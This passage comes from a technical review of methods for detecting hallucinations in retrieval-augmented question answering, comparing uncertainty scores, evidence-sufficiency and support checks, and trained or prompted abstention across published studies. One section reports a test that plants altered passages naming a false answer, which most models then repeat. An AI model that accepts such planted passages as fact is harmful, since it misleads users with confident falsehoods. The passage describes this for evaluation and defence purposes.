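RAGTruth, a collection built by Niu and colleagues, tests whether the results extend to ordinary errors. They gave six models everyday questions, each with three retrieved passages, and told the models to answer only from those passages. Two people labelled every response, and across all tasks they agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained a hallucination. Of the responses to questions, 29.1% contained at least one. A true statement counted as a hallucination if the passages did not mention it, which is close to Ansari and Agrahari's definition.

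On 875 of these answers, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.584, ranging from 0.515 with Gemma to 0.615 with Qwen. The combined score averaged 0.643, barely more than the 0.632 from average token probability alone. Ansari and Agrahari conclude that their earlier result is not an artefact of the planted edits. The figures support a weaker conclusion, that the scores retain some signal on natural errors but lose most of their advantage over guessing.

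Part of the drop may come from averaging over longer answers, since RAGTruth's answers are at least three times as long as those in the planted test. One improbable town raised perplexity from 1.11 to 1.74 in the ten-token example, but it would raise perplexity only to 1.16 in a 100-token answer with otherwise similar probabilities.

Another possible cause is that the four models were scoring answers written by other models. In *LUMINA*, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) avoided this by having each model score its own answers. They used all three RAGTruth tasks, which are answering questions, writing summaries and describing businesses. The table shows AUROC for perplexity, entropy adjusted for answer length, and SelfCheckGPT, which needs only text.

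| Model | Test set | Perplexity | Length-adjusted entropy | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | RAGTruth | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 13B | RAGTruth | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 8B | RAGTruth | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Mistral 7B | RAGTruth | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 7B | HalluRAG | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Llama 2 13B | HalluRAG | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | HalluRAG | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

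Perplexity was still weak for most models. Kuleshova and colleagues found similar results on RAGTruth's questions alone, with 0.64 for Mistral, 0.48 for Llama 2 7B and 0.46 for Llama 2 13B. *ReDeEP* (2024) reports 0.51 on RAGTruth and 0.68 on the Dolly dataset for one of its models. Using another model's probabilities therefore cannot be the main reason for the poor transfer.

### A reversal with the evidence present

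The HalluRAG results challenge the conditional view more directly. In *The HalluRAG Dataset*, Ridder and Schilling (2024) wrote questions about facts that appeared on Wikipedia after 22 February 2024, too late for the tested models to have learned them in training. They asked each question once with the passage that contained the answer and once with an unrelated passage. GPT-4o labelled the responses and matched human labels on 97.8% of the 274 sentences checked.

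Yeh and colleagues used only questions for which the model had received the right passage. Perplexity detected wrong answers poorly, with AUROCs of 0.46, 0.25 and 0.54. It should have worked well here if missing evidence and confident memory were the only causes of failure. Length-adjusted entropy reached 0.78 or more on the same answers, so there was information about errors that perplexity did not capture.

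The 0.25 for Llama 2 13B comes from a very small test. The paper's precision and recall figures are consistent with only about 12 errors among 79 answers. Ridder and Schilling also excluded the model from their main analysis because of how it behaved. But perplexity was no better than guessing for the other two models, so having the right passage is evidently not enough to make perplexity reliable.

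A passage may be in the prompt without influencing the answer. Yeh and colleagues measure that influence by comparing the model's next-token probabilities given the retrieved documents with its probabilities given random ones. If the two are nearly the same, the retrieved text is hardly constraining the answer. They combine this measure with an estimate, from the model's internal layers, of how much the model relies on parametric memory. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.86 on RAGTruth and 0.92 to 0.99 on HalluRAG. This supports the idea behind the conditional view, but the condition now depends on what the model used rather than what the retriever delivered. The method also requires access to the model's internals.

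### What carries over to text-only scores

An organisation that receives only text could use an open model to calculate the perplexity of the answers, but Ansari and Agrahari did essentially this in their RAGTruth test, with weak results. Its only other option is to compare repeated answers to the same question.

Comparing samples should still catch some errors. If the passages contain the fact, most samples should state it, so an invented detail in one answer will conflict with the others. If the fact is missing, a model with a strong memory of a wrong answer can repeat it across samples, producing silent errors like those Julka found when retrieval returned nothing.

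The 0.81–0.91 result does not carry over. Semantic entropy normally scores a question and its passages rather than a particular answer, so a correct answer and an edited version of it would get the same score. This may be why it did worse than perplexity in six of the eight combinations with planted errors. SelfCheckGPT can score a particular answer, which makes it a fairer text-only comparison.

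A reversal in perplexity also does not imply a reversal in disagreement between sampled answers, though text-only scores may still be poor detectors. For Llama 2 13B on HalluRAG, SelfCheckGPT, which measures this disagreement, had an AUROC of 0.77, while perplexity had 0.25. On RAGTruth, however, SelfCheckGPT's AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.57. Niu and colleagues also tested it on RAGTruth, using three extra samples per answer and GPT-3.5 to check consistency. Among responses to questions, it caught 58% of those with hallucinations, but only 35% of the responses it flagged contained any.

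### Evidence that would settle the question

Soudani and colleagues found that retrieval often lowered AUROC unless the model received the correct passage. This result fits the conditional view but does not isolate the cause of the drop.

A stronger test would keep the model, questions and prompt length fixed, and replace only the passage containing the decisive fact with a related passage that lacks it. Researchers would first ask each question without passages to find out what the model remembers. People would then separately label whether each response is true, whether the passages support it, and whether it is a refusal. The remaining passages can support almost no factual answer once the decisive one is gone, so researchers would need to compare scores between prompts with and without it, as well as within each group.

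The conditional view predicts that natural unsupported claims will have high perplexity when the retrieved passages contain the relevant fact. When the fact is missing, claims the model fills in from confident memory should have perplexity as low as supported answers, while guesses should still be detectable. It would count heavily against the view if removing the decisive passage made no difference, or if perplexity failed just as often on facts the model could not have learned, for which the small HalluRAG test gives slight evidence. If low perplexity stopped being a sign of error once researchers excluded refusals, a milder version would survive, in which missing evidence only makes perplexity uninformative.

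## The case for checking the evidence as well as the answer

A model can give the same answer ten times, with low perplexity, whether it copied the answer from complete passages, recalled it correctly or recalled it wrongly. Those who hold the fourth position conclude that no score computed from the answer alone is enough to detect wrong answers, and that a system must also check the passages or the search that found them.

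Checking the evidence does not establish that it is true. If the system retrieves the passage naming Edith Valler along with the faulty profile that places her childhood in Marlin, the evidence is complete and coherent but wrong. The available checks are much better at detecting missing evidence than errors like this one.

| Check | What it uses | Extra work per question |
|---|---|---|
| Do the passages suffice? | Question and passages | One call to a rating model, plus a confidence estimate |
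| Do they support this answer? | Question, passages and answer | One pass of a small trained model per passage |
| Does any passage help this model? | Question and passages | One pass of a small trained model per passage |
| Does the answer survive a different search? | Control of the search and reasoning steps | About 3 to 10 further runs |
| Do the answers, passages and retrieval record agree? | Five answers, the passages and a knowledge graph | Four further runs, one entailment check per passage and some graph look-ups |
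| Does the model decline when told to? | The prompt | None |

### Whether the passages suffice

Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in it. The answer need not be true, and the rater need not know it in advance. But the text must include every fact needed to reach the answer. For the question "Which country does Ali live in?", the text "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

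For the library question, the two correct passages together are sufficient. The passage about the architect is insufficient on its own, and so is the passage about the theatre, which doesn't identify the library's architect. The faulty profile and the passage naming Valler are also sufficient together.

Given the definition and one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. With so few cases, the 95% interval is about 87% to 96%. FLAMe, a cheaper rater, reached 88%. It processes the text in 1,600-token chunks and labels the whole context sufficient if any one chunk is, so it can miss sufficient evidence when two necessary facts fall in different chunks.

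Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate the contexts supplied with their MuSiQue questions and found that 55.4% were insufficient. When the context was insufficient, the large models of 2024 often gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. They also made errors when the context was sufficient, for example by combining the facts incorrectly, so a rating of "sufficient" does not guarantee a correct answer.

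A system could decline whenever the rating is negative, but it would then lose the 35–62% of answers that were correct despite insufficient context. Joren and colleagues therefore combined FLAMe's rating with the model's own confidence in a logistic regression:

log-odds of error = b₀ − b₁ × confidence − b₂ × sufficient

Here "sufficient" is 1 if the evidence is rated sufficient and 0 if it isn't. If b₁ were 4 and b₂ were 1, a sufficient rating would count as much as an extra 0.25 of confidence. An answer with sufficient evidence and a confidence of 0.60 would then rank equally with an answer with insufficient evidence and a confidence of 0.85. For hosted models, the researchers used a single prompt to ask for the two most likely answers and their probabilities. For open models, they sampled 20 answers and asked the model five times whether its answer was correct.

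Combining the sufficiency rating with confidence raised accuracy among accepted answers by 2–10% compared with confidence alone. Gemma 27B gained more than 10% on HotpotQA when the system accepted only its safest answers, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than 5% at about 70% coverage. On MuSiQue, where Gemma answered only 18.4% of questions correctly, the fitted weight on sufficiency was 0, so the rating had no effect.

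The rating depends only on the question and its passages, so it is the same whatever the model answers. If both correct passages are in the prompt, the answers "Ostrey" and "Leeds" would receive the same positive rating.

### Whether the passages support this answer

*SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) presents a four-step method that adds the answer to the input and labels each case as supported, refuted or insufficient. FRANQ, by Fadeeva and colleagues, also treats support separately from truth.

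1. A small language model reads the question, the answer and one passage, and estimates the probabilities that the passage supports the answer, refutes it or does neither.
2. The system summarises these estimates across all passages, recording the strongest support, the strongest refutation and how far the passages disagree.
3. A logistic regression turns the summary into a probability for each label.
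4. The system answers only if "supported" is the likeliest label and P(supported) − β × u reaches a cut-off. The penalty u grows with entropy, disagreement and conflict, and β sets its weight.

Simpler ways of combining the passages fail predictably. Taking the strongest support can make an answer look well supported because of one promising passage, even when another needed passage is missing. Averaging weakens the effect of a clear refutation when the other passages are neutral.

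Qiu and colleagues built a test of 4,026 examples from 900 HotpotQA questions. In some examples, they paired the reference answer with full evidence, evidence missing at least one necessary fact, related text, or irrelevant text. In others, they kept the evidence and changed the answer so that the text refuted it. The table gives macro-F1, which here averages a combined measure of precision and recall over the three labels. A perfect score is 1.

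| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| SURE-RAG, calibrated | 0.908 |
| One small model reading all passages together | 0.889 |
| SURE-RAG with ordinary keyword-search scores | 0.835 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.728 |
| Averaging over passages | 0.652 |
| Word overlap only | 0.610 |

The 0.835 result is the better guide to practice, because the top result used retrieval scores that a real retriever would not supply. Those scores came from how the researchers constructed the examples.

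Partial evidence was harder to recognise than irrelevant evidence. Removing a necessary fact lowered the estimated probability of support in every comparison, but only by 0.42 on average, whereas replacing all the evidence with irrelevant text lowered it by 0.80. The test covers only whether the evidence supports the answer. The answer was still true when the evidence was partial, so accepting it was an error only under the stricter definition, which also requires support.

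At 30% coverage, 16.4% of the answers SURE-RAG accepted were unsupported or refuted, compared with 25.9% for averaging. At 70% coverage, both figures were about 54%. The published figures imply that only about a third of the test answers were supported. This explains much of the result at 70% coverage, since any method that accepted that many answers would have had to accept many unsupported or refuted ones.

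Results on less artificial errors were much worse. On HaluBench, a collection of labelled answers, SURE-RAG's F1 for detecting bad answers was 0.33, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.49 for the best simple method of combining passages. Training on neatly removed facts evidently did not carry over to these errors, so an organisation would need its own labelled examples before trusting such a checker.

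By design, SURE-RAG labels "Marlin" as supported when the faulty profile is in the prompt. It could detect a problem only if another retrieved passage contradicted the profile.

### Whether any passage helps the model

Passage Utility, the method in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, takes account of what a particular model can do with a passage. During training, the researchers gave the model one passage at a time and recorded two values: a is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 otherwise, and e measures from 0 to 1 how well the passage supported the answer. The passage's utility is

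v = (a + e) / 2

A small network learned to predict utility from the question and the passage. When answering a question, the system uses the highest predicted utility among the retrieved passages as its confidence, without sampling extra answers.

In the paper's example, the question is who sings "Does He Love Me" with Reba. Gemma 2 9B correctly answered "Linda Davis" from a passage about the song, but named the wrong singers from two passages about an album of Reba's duets. The predictor gave those two passages low scores. All three passages concern Reba's duets, so judging them by topic would not have separated them well.

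Across six question sets and models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, the method matched or beat sampling scores that take more compute. It did especially well on complex questions, rare entities and questions with no answer. The operator has to train a separate predictor for each model and question set, using questions with reference answers.

An incomplete passage can score well on utility if it prompts the model to recall the right answer. This suits partial retrieval if the aim is to catch wrong answers. But the system looks only for the best single passage. Neither library passage establishes "Ostrey" on its own, so complete evidence may look little better than partial evidence.

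The formula also gives 0.5 to both a correct answer from memory and a wrong answer that the passage fully supports. A second training objective uses only correctness, which should help separate the two. But in use, the predictor has no reference answer to compare with the faulty profile, and the profile looks exactly like a useful passage.

### Whether the answer survives a different search

R2C, the method in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, is for systems that alternate between reasoning and searching. The system first answers normally. It then returns to a step in that process, makes one of three changes and continues to a new answer:

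- It rewords the search query.
- It treats the passages found so far as unhelpful and searches again.
- It summarises the evidence, checks whether the answer is supported and addresses the question, and searches again if not.

Confidence in the original answer r is the share of the B new answers r_b that match it:

C = (1/B) × Σ_b I(r_b ≡ r)

I is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In terms of Julka's mixture argument, the changes lower α, the probability that every run sees the same passages. R2C retrieved an average of 24.7 distinct documents per score, compared with 15.4 when the system restarted from the question.

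The table gives average AUROC for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model across five systems and three question sets.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| R2C | 0.820 |
| P(True) | 0.767 |
| Agreement between fresh runs | 0.743 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.575 |

R2C did about as well with three further runs (about 700 generated tokens) as rival methods that compared ten runs (about 1,700 tokens). With GPT-4o-mini, its average AUROC was 0.835, and the next best method reached 0.742. When the researchers used the scores to decide whether to answer, R2C's scores led to the right decision 80.3% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the next best method.

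It is less clear how much of the gain comes from changing the search. When the changes were tested separately, the answer-checking step alone did better than the full mixture for one of the two systems, so part of R2C's advantage may come from examining the evidence. The researchers also counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer, so some "errors" were probably correct answers in different words.

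R2C cannot help if the faulty profile is the only document about Valler's childhood, because the checking step would find that the profile supports "Marlin". It should be more useful when the correct passage exists but the original query missed it, as often happens with partial retrieval. It should also help in cases like the Osireion question, where the search settled on the wrong pharaoh. However, the averages do not show how many silent errors R2C exposed.

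### Requiring every check to agree

Julka's rule accepts an answer only if it passes three checks.

- **Answers.** The variation among the five sampled answers must be in the lower half for that question set.
- **Passages.** An entailment model compares each of the K passages with the answer. If n_E passages support it and n_C contradict it, the risk is (1 − (n_E − n_C)/K)/2, which must not exceed 0.5.
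- **Retrieval record.** The knowledge graph must connect the people, places or things in the answer to those in the question. The risk is 0 if all of them are reachable in the expected number of steps and 1 if none is reachable, and it must not exceed 0.5. The rule rejects an answer that contains nothing the graph can look up.

| Question set | Accepted | Correct among accepted | Accuracy of all answers |
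|---|---|---|---|
| RealMedQA (clinical) | 48 of 223 | 48 | 94.6% |
| HotpotQA | 6 of 238 | 5 | 60.5% |
| HotpotQA, shared collection | 26 of 218 | 21 | 66.5% |
| 2Wiki | 4 of 244 | 4 | 68.9% |
| MuSiQue | 2 of 94 | 1 | 39.4% |
| PubMedQA | 0 of 100 | – | 73.0% |
| All sets | 86 of 1,117 | 79 | 69.7% |

The checks account for only part of the rise in accuracy from 69.7% to 91.9%, because more than half of the accepted answers came from the clinical set, where nearly every answer was correct anyway. Picking as many answers at random from each set as the checks accepted would have given about 81% accuracy. 48 answers picked at random from the clinical set would all have been correct about one time in twenty.

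Outside the clinical set, 31 of the 38 answers the rule accepted were correct (82%), still better than the 64% that random picks would have averaged. Across all sets, accepting the same share of answers based on disagreement alone gave 81.4% accuracy. But to get the rule's gain, an operator would have to send 92% of questions elsewhere, including every yes-or-no question, because "yes" does not name anything in the graph.

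The passage check can pass an answer that has no support, because it rejects an answer only when contradicting passages outnumber supporting ones. On the clinical set, 74% of answers scored exactly 0.5, usually because no passage supported or contradicted them. The graph check ranked errors fairly well on the clinical set, where Julka tuned it, with an AUROC of 0.76. On 2Wiki its AUROC was 0.38, so wrong answers tended to be better connected in the graph than right ones.

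The rule would reject "Ramesses II" as the answer to the Osireion question because the contradicting passages brought the passage risk to 1, although the graph risk was an acceptable 0.44. "Estonia", the wrong answer about the Baltic Cup, had near-zero disagreement and a risk of 0 on both other checks. Julka suggests looking for contradictions between passages and checking that the graph connects the entities by the relation the question asks about, but has not tested either check.

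### Telling the model to decline

An operator could skip these checks and simply instruct the model to decline when the passages are inadequate. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this with three open models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Each prompt had five passages, in one of four conditions:

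- **Supportive.** All five slots held passages with the necessary evidence.
- **Degraded.** Related but unhelpful passages filled two slots, and the necessary evidence remained in the other three.
- **Missing.** All five passages were related but unhelpful.
- **Misleading.** One passage supported a wrong answer, and the other four were unhelpful.

Setiawan made each misleading passage by replacing the correct answer in a good passage with a wrong one. For example, in a passage that identified the singer of a song, "Tami Lynn" became "Anne Archer". This was possible for 532 of the 1,000 questions.

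| Policy | Answered, misleading | Answered, supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from the passages | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Decline if the passages are insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Decline also if a confident answer from memory differs | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Decline also if a passage contradicts a confident answer from memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

When the evidence was missing, a plain one-sentence instruction in the prompt to decline cut answering to 1% or less for every model tested and every question set, without extra computation per question. It also made the models decline some questions they had answered correctly with good passages.

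The instruction was much less effective when the passage had been altered. The models answered 41.6% of the time. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name and only 3% were correct. Setiawan's explanation is that the instruction makes a model judge whether the text is sufficient, not whether it is true. A passage that names Anne Archer as the singer is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition.

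None of the four conditions was designed to test partial retrieval, because the degraded prompts kept all the necessary evidence. The misleading HotpotQA prompts come closest, since each question needs two passages and the prompts altered one and left out the other. With the plain instruction, the models answered 14–28% of these questions, compared with 43–74% on Natural Questions. Setiawan suggests that a false name disrupts the chain of facts and makes the error easier to notice. The missing second passage could explain equally well why the models declined.

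The last two policies compare the passages with the model's answer from memory. They caught most of the altered passages but also rejected 50% and 31%, respectively, of the supportive cases that the model got right under the plain instruction. Memory was a poor standard because the models answered only 12% of the relevant questions correctly without passages. Both policies accepted a wrong answer when memory and the altered passage agreed on it. They would also add little for private contracts or manuals, because a model with no confident memory falls back on the plain instruction.

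Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined an instruction to decline with an external score:

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

A is the agreement among three answers, P is the similarity of the answer after rewording the question, and C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. The system declines to answer if S exceeds 0.55. The main test had only 50 questions, ten for each of five situations, and used three older OpenAI models.

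With the score alone as a safeguard, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered seven of the ten questions whose sources contradicted each other. Each model consistently repeated one source's claim in words that matched the text. Even the lowest values Hintsanen reports for those answers, 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, give S = 0.54, which is just low enough to pass. With the instruction, both models declined all ten questions, but they also declined one of the ten answerable questions. With both safeguards, the three models answered when they should have declined on 0–4% of all questions.

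The score was more useful for a model that followed instructions poorly. On 100 questions with no supplied text, GPT-3.5 declined to answer only 62 times when told to, while the score blocked all 100 answers. The samples are small, but together with Setiawan's results they suggest that an instruction can work when the contradiction is visible in the prompt. Setiawan's prompts included nothing meant to contradict the altered passage, so the models could check it only against their memory.

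### Training the model to decline

Joren and colleagues trained open models on examples in which "I don't know" replaced some of the answers. The models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, obtained better results with reinforcement learning, in which the model answers each training question several times and receives a reward for each attempt. For an answer, the reward is

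2y − 1 − 0.5 × (c − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and c is the average probability of its tokens. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 receives −1.41, and one with a confidence of 0.3 receives −1.05. The reward for declining is

0.5 × (2q − 1)

where q is the estimated probability that the model, when it does answer this question, is right less than half the time. If one of six attempted answers was correct, q is 0.94 and declining earns 0.44. If five of the six were correct, declining costs 0.44.

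The table shows how an 8-billion-parameter Llama model handled questions from three sets, with five retrieved passages per question. The shares are calculated from the averages that Zhang and colleagues report.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to decline when unsure | 32.9% | 30.7% | 36.5% |
| R-Tuning, trained on example refusals | 30.5% | 16.1% | 53.4% |
| TruthRL, fixed rewards | 42.2% | 20.3% | 37.5% |
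| CalibraRL | 36.0% | 14.2% | 49.8% |

CalibraRL produced less than half as many wrong answers as the instruction did, and slightly more correct ones. TruthRL, an earlier method that scores a correct answer 1, a refusal 0 and an error −1, produced more correct answers than CalibraRL but also more wrong ones. Which method is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal.

The training did not carry over equally well to all datasets. After training on TriviaQA, the model gave slightly more wrong answers than correct ones on HotpotQA. It also remained overconfident. Even training on HotpotQA itself reduced the expected calibration error on that dataset only from 0.433 to 0.348. To use this training, an organisation needs a model it can train and questions with reference answers. The main experiments used 10,000 such questions for training.

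The rewards depend on the reference answer, not on whether the passages support what the model wrote. A correct guess from memory therefore gets the same reward as an equally confident correct answer copied from the text, which would be a poor incentive in a law office that needs a document to support every claim. Zhang and colleagues also average their results over all retrieved passages, so the results do not show whether the trained model would decline to answer when a coherent passage supports the wrong answer.

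## How the definition of an error changes the measured reliability

The four positions disagree partly about what counts as an error. Ansari and Agrahari count an unsupported answer as an error even if it is true, while Julka counts only wrong answers. The same uncertainty scores can look excellent at detecting errors under one definition and useless under the other.

### Six answers under two definitions

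| Uncertainty score | Correct | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Yes | No |
| 0.2 | Yes | No |
| 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.7 | No | No |
| 0.9 | No | No |

If errors are incorrect answers, there are two errors and four good answers, which make eight pairs. Both errors score higher than every good answer, so the AUROC is 8/8, or 1.0. If errors are unsupported answers, there are four errors and two good answers, which also make eight pairs. The errors at 0.7 and 0.9 score higher than both good answers, but those at 0.1 and 0.2 score lower than both, so the AUROC is 4/8, or 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

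Fadeeva and colleagues found something similar with real claims. They tested how well several uncertainty scores detected unsupported claims, and separately false claims, in long answers by a small Llama model. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much an operator gains by discarding the most uncertain claims. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and negative for one worse than random.

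| Score | Detecting unsupported claims | Detecting false claims |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (a trained support checker) | 0.789 | 0.108 |
| Perplexity | 0.315 | −0.081 |
| P(True) | −0.242 | 0.207 |
| Probability of the claim without the passages | −0.704 | 0.018 |

Perplexity was somewhat useful for detecting unsupported claims but not false ones, while P(True) was somewhat useful for detecting false claims but not unsupported ones. The score in the last row is the probability the model assigns to a claim after the passages are removed from the prompt. A claim copied from a passage becomes improbable without it, so the supported claims looked the most doubtful. The contrast is probably sharper here than in ordinary use, because the model was prompted to draw half its claims from its own knowledge.

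### Estimating support and truth separately

FRANQ, the method of Fadeeva and colleagues, predicts whether a claim is true but uses a different score depending on whether the passages support it:

P(true) = P(supported) × P(true | supported) + (1 − P(supported)) × P(true | unsupported)

FRANQ uses AlignScore to estimate P(supported). For short answers, it bases its estimate on semantic entropy in the supported case and on the sum-of-eigenvalues score in the unsupported case. For long answers, it uses the claim's probability with the passages if the claim is supported and without them if it is unsupported.

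Suppose the model answers "Ostrey" to the library question when it has only the passage about the architect. If P(supported) is 0.1, P(true | supported) is 0.9 and P(true | unsupported) is 0.8, the FRANQ score is 0.09 + 0.72 = 0.81. FRANQ would accept this answer, although a support checker would reject it. If the samples disagreed and P(true | unsupported) fell to 0.3, the score would be 0.36.

FRANQ needs labelled examples to convert raw uncertainty scores into probabilities. The best version fits one conversion on supported examples and another on unsupported ones. The table shows the AUROC for incorrect short answers, calculated by averaging the published results for four question sets. Each question had five retrieved passages.

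| Method | Llama 3B | Falcon 3B |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore alone | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Degree score | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Classifier trained on all the scores | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| FRANQ without labelled examples | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| FRANQ with separate conversions | 0.80 | 0.73 |

FRANQ beat the best single score by only about 0.01, and without labelled examples it did worse than the degree score. On long answers, its AUROC for detecting false claims from Llama 3B was about 0.64. Distinguishing whether the retrieved text supports a claim from whether the claim is true clarifies what the results mean, but it has not yet made errors much easier to detect.

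The researchers also had GPT-4o insert plausible errors into half of the passages. FRANQ still ranked first or tied for first, but the researchers had changed its score for supported answers to one that ignores the passages. An operator would have to know that the passages were unreliable before making that change.

### Ignored evidence and missing evidence

A model may give a correct but unsupported answer because it lacked evidence or because it ignored the evidence it had. Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*. They split 1,500 medical questions and 3,000 HotpotQA questions into facets, sub-questions that each need one fact. Three models each answered every facet using the passages alone, memory alone, and both together.

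| Category | Pattern | Medical facets | HotpotQA facets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence missing | No relevant passage, and the passages-only run declines | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Evidence misaligned | Passages on the subject contradict the answer or fail to support it | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| Evidence overridden | The passages-only run fails, but a run that can use memory succeeds | 28.4% | 42.3% |
| Evidence helpful | The memory-only run fails, but the passages-only run succeeds | 38.1% | 37.6% |
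| Robust | All three runs succeed | 19.0% | 13.6% |

Elchafei and colleagues conclude that models override retrieved evidence far more often than retrieval fails to find it. But they infer this from the conditions under which the model answers correctly, and missing facts can produce the same results. In their example, one facet is which Oklahoma player took part in the 1951 Sugar Bowl. The retrieved passages closely matched the question's subject, but an automatic check found no support in them for the answer, Billy Vessels. The model declined to answer when restricted to the passages and answered correctly from memory. They class this as overridden evidence, whereas Joren and colleagues would call the context insufficient.

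The share of facets with missing evidence also ranged from 0.1% for Llama to 20.6% for Gemini on the medical questions. All three models used the same facets and retriever, so the share should have been about equal for all of them if it measured what the retriever missed. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, which judged the passages directly, found that about half of the steps could not be answered from them. The 28.4% and 7.0% are therefore weak evidence about how often models ignore good passages.

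The study did not test uncertainty scores, but its categories are relevant to deciding which answers count as errors when testing such scores. An "overridden" facet is one that the model got right in at least one run that allowed memory. Like the answers scored 0.1 and 0.2 in the worked example, many of these answers would count as errors if judged by whether the retrieved text supports them, but as correct if judged by whether they are true.

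### Refusals

A refusal is neither a true nor a false answer, and it usually gets a low uncertainty score. Mason and Anand (2026) point out in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that models trained to decline produce "I don't know" with low entropy, so entropy cannot distinguish an honest refusal from a confident correct answer.

The effect on AUROC can be large in either direction. Let A be the AUROC among attempted answers, and suppose every refusal has a lower score than every attempted answer. If refusals make up a share r of the errors, the measured value is

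AUROC = (1 − r) × A

If they instead make up a share r of the good outcomes, it is

AUROC = (1 − r) × A + r

With A = 0.6 and r = 0.5, the first rule gives 0.3 and the second gives 0.8. A weak score can therefore look reversed or fairly strong, depending only on how the researchers label refusals.

The first formula also gives the share of refusals needed to produce the reversals that Ansari and Agrahari found with a single passage. If perplexity were uninformative among the attempted answers (A = 0.5), refusals would have to make up 43% of Gemma's unsupported answers to produce its AUROC of 0.285, and 60% of Qwen's to produce 0.200.

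In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about entities in a knowledge graph, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave descriptions that matched the entity 38.8% of the time, but Llama, which declined far more of the questions it could not answer, had a hallucination rate of 30.0%, compared with 58.7% for Gemma.

Researchers handle refusals in at least three ways. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detectors, counts them as hallucinations. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) puts expressed uncertainty in its own category and reserves "hallucination" for incorrect answers that the model commits to. Fadeeva and colleagues exclude refusals, which made up 56% of Llama 3B's responses on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The high AUROCs on that set, up to 0.88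 for FRANQ, therefore cover fewer than half of the questions.

The best control is to label refusals separately, compute AUROC on attempted answers only, and report the refusal rate beside it. Without that rate, a reader cannot tell whether a model answers well or attempts only the easy questions.

### Answer length

Many studies label answers automatically with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer in the same order. Suppose the reference is "Ostrey" and the model writes "Edith Valler grew up in the town of Ostrey". One of the answer's nine words matches, so precision is 1/9 and recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.2. A common rule treats any score below 0.3 as a hallucination, so it labels this correct answer an error because it is a full sentence.

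If an uncertainty score also rises with length, it will appear to detect these false errors. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that labelling mistakes correlated with a score consistently raise or lower its AUROC. Mistakes unrelated to the score add noise and can pull AUROC towards 0.5, but they do not favour any method.

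In *The Illusion of Progress*, switching from ROUGE-L labels to labels from an AI judge lowered perplexity's AUROC from 0.852 to 0.584 and semantic entropy's from 0.836 to 0.729 when Mistral 7B answered real Google queries. The effect depended on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same switch barely changed perplexity's AUROC on those queries and raised it from 0.733 to 0.789 on TriviaQA.

Length can also be a real sign of error, because models sometimes write more when they invent an answer. Mason and Anand tested four small models on 100 questions with known answers and 100 with none, such as questions about nonexistent people. The models responded acceptably 75.8% of the time. Checking a random 30% of responses and replacing any fabrications with refusals would have raised this to about 83%. Checking the longest 30% raised it to 87.6%, and checking the 30% with the highest entropy raised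 it to 90.2%. Length alone achieved more than half of entropy's gain over random checking.

Researchers should therefore label answers as right or wrong by their meaning and report how well answer length alone detects errors. Santilli and colleagues found that length was competitive with other methods when the labels were based on word overlap, but ranked last when AI judges supplied them. Researchers can remove the effect of length more directly by matching correct and incorrect answers by length, as Ansari and Agrahari did with their planted errors.

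### AI judges

An AI judge avoids the problem with word overlap but may apply a different definition of error than the researchers intended. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had a person label 900 responses from three small models for factual correctness. They then gave seven AI judges two kinds of instruction, either to check whether the short reference answer supported everything in the response or to check whether the response contained a contradiction or a false specific claim.

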